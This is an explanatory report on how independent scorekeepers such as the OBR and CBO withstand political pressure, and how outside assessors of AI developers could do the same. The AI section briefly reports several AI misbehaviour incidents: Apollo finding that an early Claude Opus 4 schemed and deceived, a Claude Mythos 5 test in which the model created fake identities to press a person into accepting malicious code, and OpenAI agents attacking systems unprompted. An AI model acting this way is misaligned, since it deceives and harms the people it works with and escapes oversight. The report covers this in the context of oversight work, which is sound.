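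Curtice and colleagues estimated a saving of £37-55 billion a year for Britain by multiplying the government's gross debt, about £3.1 trillion, by 1.2% and 1.8%, the ends of a range from three international studies. Their figure is best read as an upper estimate. Most government bonds pay an interest rate fixed on the day of sale, so if investors lost confidence tomorrow, the extra cost would build up over many years as old bonds matured. Countries that adopt strict rules may also be more careful with money to begin with, in which case some of their cheaper borrowing has nothing to do with the rules or the monitor.

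Research suggests that the design of fiscal councils, the general name for bodies like the OBR, matters a great deal. In *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014), the IMF economists Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda compared councils across countries and linked better budget outcomes to councils that were free of political control, produced or assessed forecasts, monitored fiscal rules and were prominent in public debate. These are also correlations, but they imply that a government could keep a council in name and lose most of the benefit, as Hungary probably did.

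Investors pay less attention to the details than politicians often suppose. Robert Chote, the OBR's chair from 2010 to 2020, told the Lords it was "not very likely" that the bond market was obsessed with whether a government met or missed its rule by £1 billion. He thought investors took a longer view, which could include whether ministers treated the fiscal council seriously. An independent forecaster does not guarantee cheap borrowing. Lord Petitgas asked Chote why Britain, with its robust OBR, paid more to borrow than some G7 countries in worse shape. Chote said he did not know, but mentioned global trends and possible changes in the demand for government debt.

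Britain's 2022 mini-budget is still the best evidence that investors can punish a government for shutting out its fiscal scorekeeper, though the missing forecast was only one cause of that crisis. No comparable crisis followed when President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025. Scorekeepers therefore can't rely on investors to protect them, and any protection comes only after the damage has begun.

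### Why a charge of bias works

Politicians, journalists and voters who do not need a score for any procedure will use it only if they can learn something from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much they should learn from a score and why accusing the scorekeeper of bias works.

Imagine 100 bills, of which 50 are costly and 50 are not. Before the score arrives, a reader has no idea which kind a particular bill is, so the probability that it is costly is 50%. Suppose the reader believes that the scorekeeper calls 80% of costly bills costly and wrongly says the same of 20% of the others. It will then give unfavourable scores to 40 costly bills and 10 others. Of the 50 bills with unfavourable scores, 40 really are costly, so the probability rises from 50% to 80%. As a formula:

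P(costly, given an unfavourable score) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Suppose critics persuade the reader that the scorekeeper is hostile to the bill's sponsors, and the reader comes to believe it gives unfavourable scores to 95% of costly bills and 60% of the others. An unfavourable score then raises the probability that the bill is costly to only 61%, because the reader expected one almost regardless of the bill. If the reader instead thinks the scorekeeper favours the sponsors, and gives unfavourable scores to only 50% of costly bills and 5% of the others, the same score raises the probability to 91%.

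| What the reader believes about the scorekeeper | Costly bills it calls costly | Other bills it calls costly | Probability the bill is costly after an unfavourable score | After a favourable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Hostile to the sponsors | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Friendly to the sponsors | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

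The scorekeeper's work is the same in every row. A critic can remove most of a score's effect by changing what readers believe about the people who produced it, without finding any error in the score.

The last column shows why sponsors might prefer to allege bias rather than incompetence. Readers who think the office is incompetent will dismiss all its estimates, but readers who think it is biased against the sponsors will dismiss only the unfavourable ones and find the favourable ones especially convincing, because a hostile office would be reluctant to publish them. By this logic, the White House was consistent in 2025 when it called the CBO partisan and then publicised the CBO's estimate of tariff revenue.

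The same arithmetic explains why a scorekeeper's defenders keep mentioning who appointed its director. Phillip Swagel said he was a Republican, and Republicans had chosen Keith Hall. Both facts gave readers a reason to move from the second row of the table towards the third. Reischauer's analysis of the Clinton plan was damaging partly because Democrats had chosen him.

An experiment in the political scientist Adam Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017) supports this. He showed Americans the false claim that Obama's health law would create "death panels" to decide who received care, along with corrections from different sources. A correction from a Republican politician, who had no partisan reason to defend the law, worked best, whatever the reader's politics. Berinsky tested news stories, not budget estimates, but his readers were making the kind of judgement the table describes.

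People who have already made up their minds will hardly respond to a score. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that a bill is costly, and trusts the scorekeeper completely, should raise that estimate to 17% after an unfavourable score. That person can still vote for the bill without being dishonest or irrational. A scorekeeper therefore has the most effect on undecided people, which may be enough to change the outcome of a close vote.

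### When other estimators agree

Similar estimates from outside groups are one of the better defenses against a charge of bias. Elmendorf gave MPs an example from 2025. The CBO thought the tax and spending law would have very little effect on economic growth, while the administration predicted a huge one. At least three university or think-tank groups made their own estimates, all close to the CBO's. Elmendorf did not think the outlying figure had persuaded many people or helped the administration's credibility.

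Suppose a second scorekeeper also calls the bill costly, and that it is as accurate as the even-handed one in the table but makes its mistakes independently. Both will call a bill costly for 32 of the 50 costly bills and only 2 of the others, so the probability that this bill is costly rises from 80% to 94%. If the second scorekeeper copies the first, or otherwise makes all the same mistakes, the probability stays at 80%.

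Economists sometimes make the same mistakes. Ben Clift, a political economist at the University of Warwick who has written a book about the OBR, told the Treasury Committee in March 2026 that forecasters had spent years expecting Britain to return to its growth rate from before the financial crisis, while hardly anyone in neighbouring fields, such as economic geography, believed it would. David Miles recalled that the OBR's assumption for annual productivity growth had fallen in steps from slightly over 2% in 2010 to 1%. Most outside forecasters were also too optimistic at first, so their agreement with the OBR then was weak evidence that it was right. Clift suggested that an advisory board with a wider range of economic views could test the OBR's assumptions.

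Rivals also need the time and information to do the work. Van Geest pointed out that Britain has respected independent institutes, including the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which examines party manifestos. Yuan Yang, a Labour MP on the committee, replied that the institute's analysis had not played a big part in the last election. Outside groups can help confirm an official estimate, but few politicians feel obliged to respond to them when there isn't one.

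### Published errors and no advice

Scorekeepers try to earn trust by publishing their methods and mistakes, and by refusing to tell politicians what to do. Tom Josephs said that the OBR's annual review of its own forecasts helped it notice when it was repeatedly wrong in the same direction. Miles argued that nobody can judge whether a forecaster is impartial without seeing how it reached its numbers. He compared the worst of the Treasury's pre-2010 Budget documents to "Soviet propaganda".

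A scorekeeper that publishes its errors can use its record to defend itself, as the CBO could when critics accused it of favouring Obamacare. Critics can also use those errors against it, as Mulvaney did in 2017. Hiding its forecasts would make the office harder to embarrass, but would also deprive it of that defence.

When people told Elmendorf that nobody had elected him, he agreed, and said that was why the CBO made no policy recommendations. When congressional leaders of both parties asked him whether they could do something, he said it was up to them. He also never spoke to the head of the White House budget office or to political appointees at the Treasury. His analysts talked to civil servants there, so the CBO could get technical information without giving politicians a chance to apply pressure.

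The OBR cannot keep that distance from the government because it relies on departments for much of its modelling. Elmendorf would fund it to forecast tax revenue itself. He did not expect the forecasts to be better, only more visibly separate from the government's. About ten people at the CBO spend part of their time on the basic revenue forecast, so the cost would be noticeable but manageable. Josephs argued instead that the OBR sees so much government information because it produces the official forecast, and that a council that did not produce the official forecast could not publish as much. More distance might therefore make the OBR look more independent but leave it less well informed.

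Staying silent on policy also has drawbacks. In November 2025 the OBR stayed quiet while false stories about its forecast circulated. Van Geest said the OBR was far more open about its work than the CPB had ever been, but felt it had less freedom to act. When the Dutch government set aside more for defence than it seemed able to spend, the CPB forecast lower spending and explained why. The OBR, by contrast, has to accept a government's stated plans.

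A scorekeeper that avoids advocacy still has to make judgements. Lydia Prieg, chief economist of the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, told the Treasury Committee that she believed everyone at the OBR was trying to be objective. But published research rarely agrees on a single number for effects such as that of public investment on growth, so the office has to choose one. Even the habit of choosing from the middle of the range is a judgement that favours existing ways of doing things. Clift added that the choice often falls to one person on the three-member committee and might change when that person leaves.

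Consistent rules can limit favouritism, though they also produce odd results. The OBR counts a policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity only if it amounts to at least 0.1% of output by the fifth year. Van Geest thought it sensible to ignore effects that are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. Elmendorf noted that under any such threshold, one infrastructure plan can score zero while a slightly larger one gets credit. Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the OBR had scored a planning bill while it was still going through Parliament but had not scored an employment rights bill that was also going through, which is harder to defend. The CBO avoids most arguments of this kind because the law specifies when it must score a bill.

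All of this costs money, and van Geest thought that a gradual loss of funding was a greater danger to an office than the dismissal of its head. Everyone notices when a government fires the head. If it lets the budget shrink, the work gets worse, the office loses its reputation and eventually nobody objects to closing it. She called this "the way to kill an organisation". Her review recommended that a Chancellor should have to tell the Treasury Committee about any planned major cut, which would make the cut public but would not stop it.

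### Do people trust the scorekeepers?

The people Van Geest's team interviewed for her review said, at least in private, that they considered the OBR independent and impartial. However, they were people who dealt with the office, and she does not say how many there were. Their private confidence, despite so much public criticism of the OBR, suggests that some politicians attack it without believing what they say.

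The OECD's index rates fiscal councils on their independence, analysis, communications and impact. Curtice and colleagues report that the OBR scored 3.08 out of 4, compared with an average of 1.79, and was also above average on independence. But the index measures how well a country has designed its council, and good design did not protect Hungary's original Fiscal Council from political attack.

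The 2023 edition of *Public Confidence in Official Statistics*, by the National Centre for Social Research, found that nearly nine in ten people who gave an opinion said they trusted the Office for National Statistics, which measures the British economy and population. That office reports what has already happened and does not judge whether a Chancellor can afford a promise, so the result may be weak evidence of public trust in the OBR.

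None of these figures measures what voters think of the CBO or the OBR, or shows whether attacks have changed their minds. The government, Parliament and investors all kept using the OBR's numbers after the 2025 leak, although the OBR's own investigators thought it had "inflicted heavy damage on the OBR's reputation". James Murray read that passage to MPs in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament. The leak was a failure of website security, which has no bearing on the quality of a forecast.

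### Do scorekeepers have too much power?

Some critics think the problem is that scorekeepers are already credible enough. The New Economics Foundation's *A democratic fiscal framework* (2025) argues that the OBR has an "effective veto" over elected ministers. If the OBR changes a disputed assumption about productivity, the Chancellor may have to raise taxes or cut spending to meet the fiscal rules, even though voters didn't choose the assumption and respectable economists might have chosen a different one.

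Under the paper's proposal, the Treasury would make the official forecast again and judge the fiscal rules against it, but two new bodies would scrutinise its work. An Office for Fiscal Transparency would take over the OBR's forecasting staff and publish every disagreement with the Treasury. A Fiscal Policy Committee would then say which side it found more convincing. Prieg told MPs that the committee might have nine members, who would be free to disagree with each other, as members of Germany's Council of Economic Experts are. The Chancellor could go ahead if some members supported the Chancellor's view and there was decent evidence for it, but would face strong political pressure to give way if none did.

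*Ending TreasuryInduced Decline* (2026), by the campaign group The 99% Organisation, goes further. It calls delegating the most important economic decisions irresponsible and demands their return to "elected hands".

Dan Davies, a writer on economics and finance, makes a more technical objection in *headroom on the headroom* (2026). He argues that every six months the OBR announces either a "war chest" or a "black hole", largely by chance. Headroom is the small difference between two enormous forecasts, so it swings unpredictably. Ministers find it hard to cut staff or running costs at short notice, so they adjust investment instead. Road and hospital projects then stop and start repeatedly, which makes them more expensive to build.

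Evidence to the Treasury Committee supports Davies on the swings. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, said that government spending and revenue are each about £1.5 trillion a year. If spending were 1% higher than forecast and revenue 1% lower, borrowing would rise by about £30 billion, twice the headroom at the October 2026 Budget. At the same hearing, Ruth Curtice gave a smaller example. The OBR bases its forecast of interest costs on ten days of market rates, which she thought was too short a period for something so sensitive. By 17 March 2026, two weeks after the OBR's spring forecast, rates had moved enough to undo all the improvement since November.

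### The replies from Parliament

Two parliamentary committees examined these arguments in 2026, and both sided with the OBR. According to Wired-Gov's summary, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee found in April that politicians of all parties had begun to describe the OBR as policing government policy. The committee called this misguided, saying that the OBR was a referee applying rules the government had written for itself and that ministers were free to disagree with it.

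A Chancellor is legally free to disagree with the OBR. In Parallel Parliament's *Budget Responsibility Bill Debate*, the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer said that any Chancellor "with some backbone" could reject its conclusions. But the New Economics Foundation described the OBR's veto as "effective" rather than legal, and the risk of higher borrowing costs may make that freedom of little use in practice.

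Elmendorf and van Geest both thought governments should be able to disagree with official forecasters if they had evidence. Dutch ministers and the CPB regularly publish different budget forecasts without scandal, though van Geest said the differences are small and never determine whether the government has any fiscal room left. Elmendorf warned that people will always suspect a government of optimism. He also recalled a senator telling an earlier CBO director, "You are not God," and said nobody at the CBO thought they were. The office had influence because people found its estimates credible, he said, but politicians made the decisions. That answer fits the CBO better than the OBR, since no American president has to adopt the CBO's forecast.

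A stronger reply is that Chancellors give the OBR most of its power by leaving themselves so little headroom. Miles told MPs that if headroom fell from £5 billion to minus £5 billion, the chance of meeting the rule might drop from 51% to 49%. That almost meaningless change would transform the politics of the Budget. King told the Lords that headroom was small for political reasons, because colleagues asked to spend it as soon as it grew. With much more headroom, the forecast could swing from one Budget to the next without forcing the government to cancel projects such as hospitals.

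Richard Hughes made a related point to the Lords after he left the OBR. City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules* quotes him as saying that the current rules were among the loosest Britain had ever had, and that he saw little sign of them constraining the government's ability to support the economy. He was defending a system he used to run, but King, who criticised parts of it, agreed that the debt rule was very loose.

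Davies anticipated the argument about headroom and was not persuaded. He pointed out that fiscal outcomes have been worse since the OBR arrived in 2010 than before. That is true of public debt, which has risen a great deal. But Chote told the Lords that nobody can know what would have happened if Chancellors had kept writing their own forecasts, and the period included a pandemic and an energy crisis. King estimated that a country hit by a large shock every ten years or so must reduce its debt by 1% to 2% of GDP a year in normal times to keep it level over the long run. British governments have rarely attempted that, and the OBR cannot make them.

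The Lords committee's answer to the critics is weak on one point, the complaint that the OBR gives too little credit to policies that help the economy slowly. The committee replied that ministers can adopt such policies anyway, and that if they work, the benefits will appear in later forecasts. But a Chancellor has to meet the fiscal rule in this year's forecast, and may have to cut something else to pay for a policy whose benefits the OBR will recognise only after the next election.

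The Treasury Committee took up that problem, receiving 27 written submissions and holding four hearings before it reported on 23 September 2026. The committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) summarised its conclusions. The committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence, and said that calls for reform often came from people who wanted more money to spend. Its chair, Meg Hillier, mocked the idea of the OBR as "a wielder of dark powers" and blamed Chancellors for running "razor-thin margins".

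The committee recommended that the OBR publish an additional ten-year forecast. Elmendorf had argued for one because education, infrastructure and some tax cuts produce much of their benefit after the fifth year, while the cost of extra debt also grows over time. Van Geest saw advantages too, but doubted that the evidence was precise enough to credit particular education or infrastructure plans with higher growth. Ministers could use the new forecast to make a better argument for investing, but it would not affect the fiscal rules or give them more headroom, so it would not resolve the complaint about an effective veto.

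Changing the rule itself might do more. Elmendorf suggested a target with a margin, such as £100 plus or minus 5%, so that a trivial forecast change would not turn a pass into a failure. The Institute for Fiscal Studies had proposed replacing the single test with traffic lights, which both witnesses disliked. Van Geest explained that the CPB had once used arrows instead of decimals when assessing manifestos, and parties soon worked out how small a change would earn them an upward arrow. The Lords committee preferred to keep the existing rules and add much larger buffers, along with a commitment that, in normal times, debt should be lower in the third year of a forecast than in the first.

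The critics have identified a real problem, because a disputed assumption can change a Budget and voters cannot remove the people who made it. But their main remedy would return the official forecast to the department with the strongest reason to be optimistic. The Dutch arrangement is a more promising compromise, since it keeps the economic forecast independent while making ministers answer for their own budget numbers. However, it depends on ministers and forecasters tolerating small disagreements in public, and British politicians have had little practice at this.

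Hillier asked the new Chancellor and the rest of the government to defend the OBR's independence "clearly and regularly". On 1 October the inquiry's web page listed no government response to the report. Four weeks later John Healey based his first Budget on the OBR's forecast.

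## What pressure do outside assessors of AI developers already face?

No public office publishes independent estimates of AI risk the way the OBR publishes forecasts for a British Budget. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, mostly assess these systems themselves. They test whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and whether it might escape its developer's control. A few outside groups check parts of this work, usually at a developer's invitation.

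### Who assesses the developers

The British government has run its own testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, since 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 also lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers.

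The best-known private assessor is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing for deception.

Commercial auditors are about to join the outside assessors of AI developers. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the 31st. The promise is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

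None of these assessors appears to publish a probability of catastrophe that readers could compare with a developer's. METR comes closest, but it states its conclusions in words. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a "very low" risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument for that claim in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it, but it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

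In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger.

Developers have had little reason to attack verdicts like these, which criticise the reasoning but accept the result. Republicans attacked the CBO when its estimates threatened a bill they wanted to pass. The nearest equivalent in AI came in 2025, when Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice, said that further training had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version, so the warning did not prevent the model's launch.

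### Access and permission to publish

A METR team worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on computing power, headcount and test results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

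Readers cannot check that estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is believable because the missing material included estimates of how much its methods had improved, which would be valuable to a competitor. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a conclusion depended on something Anthropic had removed.

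An outsider could not tell whether Anthropic made a cut to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment, though nothing suggests that it was hiding an unwelcome finding. The CBO answered charges of bias in 2017 partly by pointing to its published methods. METR is much less able to answer that way when a developer controls the evidence.

Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so no finding was suppressed. METR also published its criticism of redactions despite its concern, noted in Bot Mutiny, that doing so could affect its future access to companies.

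Earlier restrictions were lighter. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the report had left out, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and said none of it affected the conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly sabotage people's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot study that winter with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redactions mattered to its conclusions unless the text noted otherwise.

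The heaviest redactions came with some of the deepest access. This may be hard to avoid, because an assessor who sees more of a company's secrets has more that it cannot publish.

Assessors have also been short of time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, and said its testing had been brief and its access limited. That month the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The likely cause was competition to release models quickly, which reduces the time all testers get, whatever they find.

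Developers have sound reasons for some of this caution. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Assessors have tried to address the first concern with stricter security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

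Tests can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny lists a case in which, according to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to press a real person to accept malicious code into a software project. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour was worth discovering, but a developer could fairly ask about an assessor's precautions before giving it a powerful model.

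### A desk inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. One reason he gave was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, had attacked computer systems without being told to. METR had investigated the incident, and Amodei drew on its findings.

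EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and desks at Anthropic by mid-October. It quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator too.

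Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic made its promise voluntarily and could withdraw it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called the access "permanent", but so far the word describes Anthropic's intention and not a legal duty.

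### Who pays the assessors, and who hires them

METR has never accepted money from an AI company. It relies on donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office and receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute. But developers give METR large amounts of free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If they stopped, METR would have to raise money to pay for that use or do less work.

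METR's relationships may matter more than its income. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The field is small, and many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at a developer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

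Developers also recruit from the people who assess them. During the 2026 project at Anthropic, one member of the METR team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The offer may have had nothing to do with METR's findings, because AI companies want to hire almost anyone with these skills. But an assessor who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer has a reason to soften criticism of that developer.

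These ties give a sceptic a reason to discount METR's agreement that the risk is low, and to take its criticism of Anthropic's evidence more seriously. They do not prove that METR's verdicts are too lenient, just as donations by CBO employees did not prove that their estimates favoured Democrats.

Commercial auditors can have conflicts of interest. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The evaluators it has named are METR, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but the partners who sell Claude would not welcome a damning report from their colleagues.

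### Subpoenas and terms of use

The best-known legal pressure fell on critics of OpenAI, none of which had assessed its models. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home that August. It covered his private messages about a California AI safety bill, among other things.

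Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing it. Encode said it had received no money from Musk. A company facing a billionaire rival in court may reasonably ask whether he is paying its other opponents, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about state legislation to find out.

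The subpoenas targeted campaigners and their funding, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes unwelcome test results. They do show how a dispute with a rich developer can harm a small organisation. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also received a subpoena, said insurers then refused to cover the group.

Developers' terms of use affect testers more directly. Anyone can test a publicly sold model, but the terms commonly forbid bypassing its safeguards or reverse-engineering it, which a safety researcher may need to do. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking developers to promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith testing. The organisers said that some researchers had already lost their accounts and that others avoided the work for fear of losing theirs.

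Developers reply that the rules exist to stop criminals and competitors, who often behave just like researchers. Some run programmes that give approved researchers special access or pay for reports of flaws. But the company being tested decides which researchers to approve.

When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it showed that ChatGPT could reproduce passages of its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. This was an attack on evidence, but the evidence came from an opponent in a lawsuit rather than an outside assessor. OpenAI also had a substantive point, since it matters whether ordinary users would ever see such output.

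### Pressure on government testers

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new duties included resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology and examining the risks of rival countries' AI. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also continued to test American models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

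Trump had promised to undo President Biden's AI policy, which included the institute, and there is no sign that a particular finding provoked the change. Britain had renamed its own institute four months earlier, replacing "Safety" with "Security", as ministers shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The American case shows how easily a minister can redirect a testing body inside a department. Congress had not written the institute's duties into law, so Lutnick did not need congressional consent.

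The administration later returned to testing, on terms the industry could accept. A draft of the June 2026 order gave the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump postponed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised him on AI, and the final version allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land. Developers can reasonably object that three months is a long delay when competitors release new models every few weeks, but a shorter period gives testers less chance of finding a problem.

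The details of the federal review are confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish the framework behind it. Parts of a national-security test have to stay secret, but without the framework outsiders can't judge how demanding the review is.

Industry money has gone mainly into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The group says it wants one national set of rules rather than a different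 set in each state. Anthropic has put $20 million into an opposing group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

This money may affect assessors, although none of it was aimed at them, because the politicians it helps or harms will decide what powers assessors get.

### The fight over who may be an evaluator

Two proposals for a federal law would both require outside checks on frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic circulated its own draft privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. They treat evaluators very differently:

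| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations licensed by a new Commerce Department official | Evaluators that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | The official writes them | None, and the department may not add any |
| Conflicts of interest | Rules attached to the licence | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
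| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary has emergency powers | A federal court decides, without deferring to the evaluators |

The left column draws on a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) and on PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The right column comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

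Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. Calvin of Encode, who received OpenAI's subpoena, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He mainly complained that the draft would make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim agreed, though he thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of automated AI research.

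The draft does give evaluators one useful duty, which is to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding it, so a developer could not keep the warning to itself. But Anthropic's version would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, leaving fewer alternatives if the federal rules proved weak.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave critics that weekend. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see how Anthropic's existing proposals would look as a bill. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz was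 unconvinced because, in his view, a bill that a company circulates shows legislators what it would settle for.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve itself. Such a law could turn Anthropic's voluntary access for METR into an obligation for the whole industry. Amodei has an interest in binding competitors to rules his company already follows, but the law would also make it harder for Anthropic to stop following them.

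Hashim suspects that Anthropic's draft was weak because the company feared the government more than it feared lax auditors. The administration had already singled it out for hostile treatment. The risk of government retaliation is a fair objection to licensing. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who issues licences under the FRONTIER Act, and that official could refuse one to an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the administration or a favoured company. Self-certification removes that danger, but evaluators would still compete for the approval of the developers who pay them.

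Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its licences as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for using specialists from the industry and letting standards change as the technology does. The licensed organisations would judge whether the largest developers' safety plans were adequate, and separate auditors would check whether developers followed those plans. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether enough qualified organisations exist to do the work. Trump is trying to put that office under one of his own budget officials.

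LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

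## How could an independent scorer of AI risk withstand that pressure?

An AI risk scorer would be an independent office that published its own estimates of the risks developers claim to have measured. Several existing proposals come close. They differ mainly in who chooses and pays the assessors and in what happens after a bad estimate, and those choices affect how easily a developer could influence the result.

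### Proposals for an official scorer

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the closest proposal to such a scorer, *How to pace the US frontier*. Under the proposal, the government would require frontier developers to give several outside assessors the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a developer's work over a set period ends in disaster for humanity. The government would average these estimates, weighting the assessors the same way for every developer, and could forbid any developer to exceed a limit such as 1% a month. A developer that won over one assessor would only partly shift the average. But the group concedes that companies would press the assessors to find little risk, and that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased.

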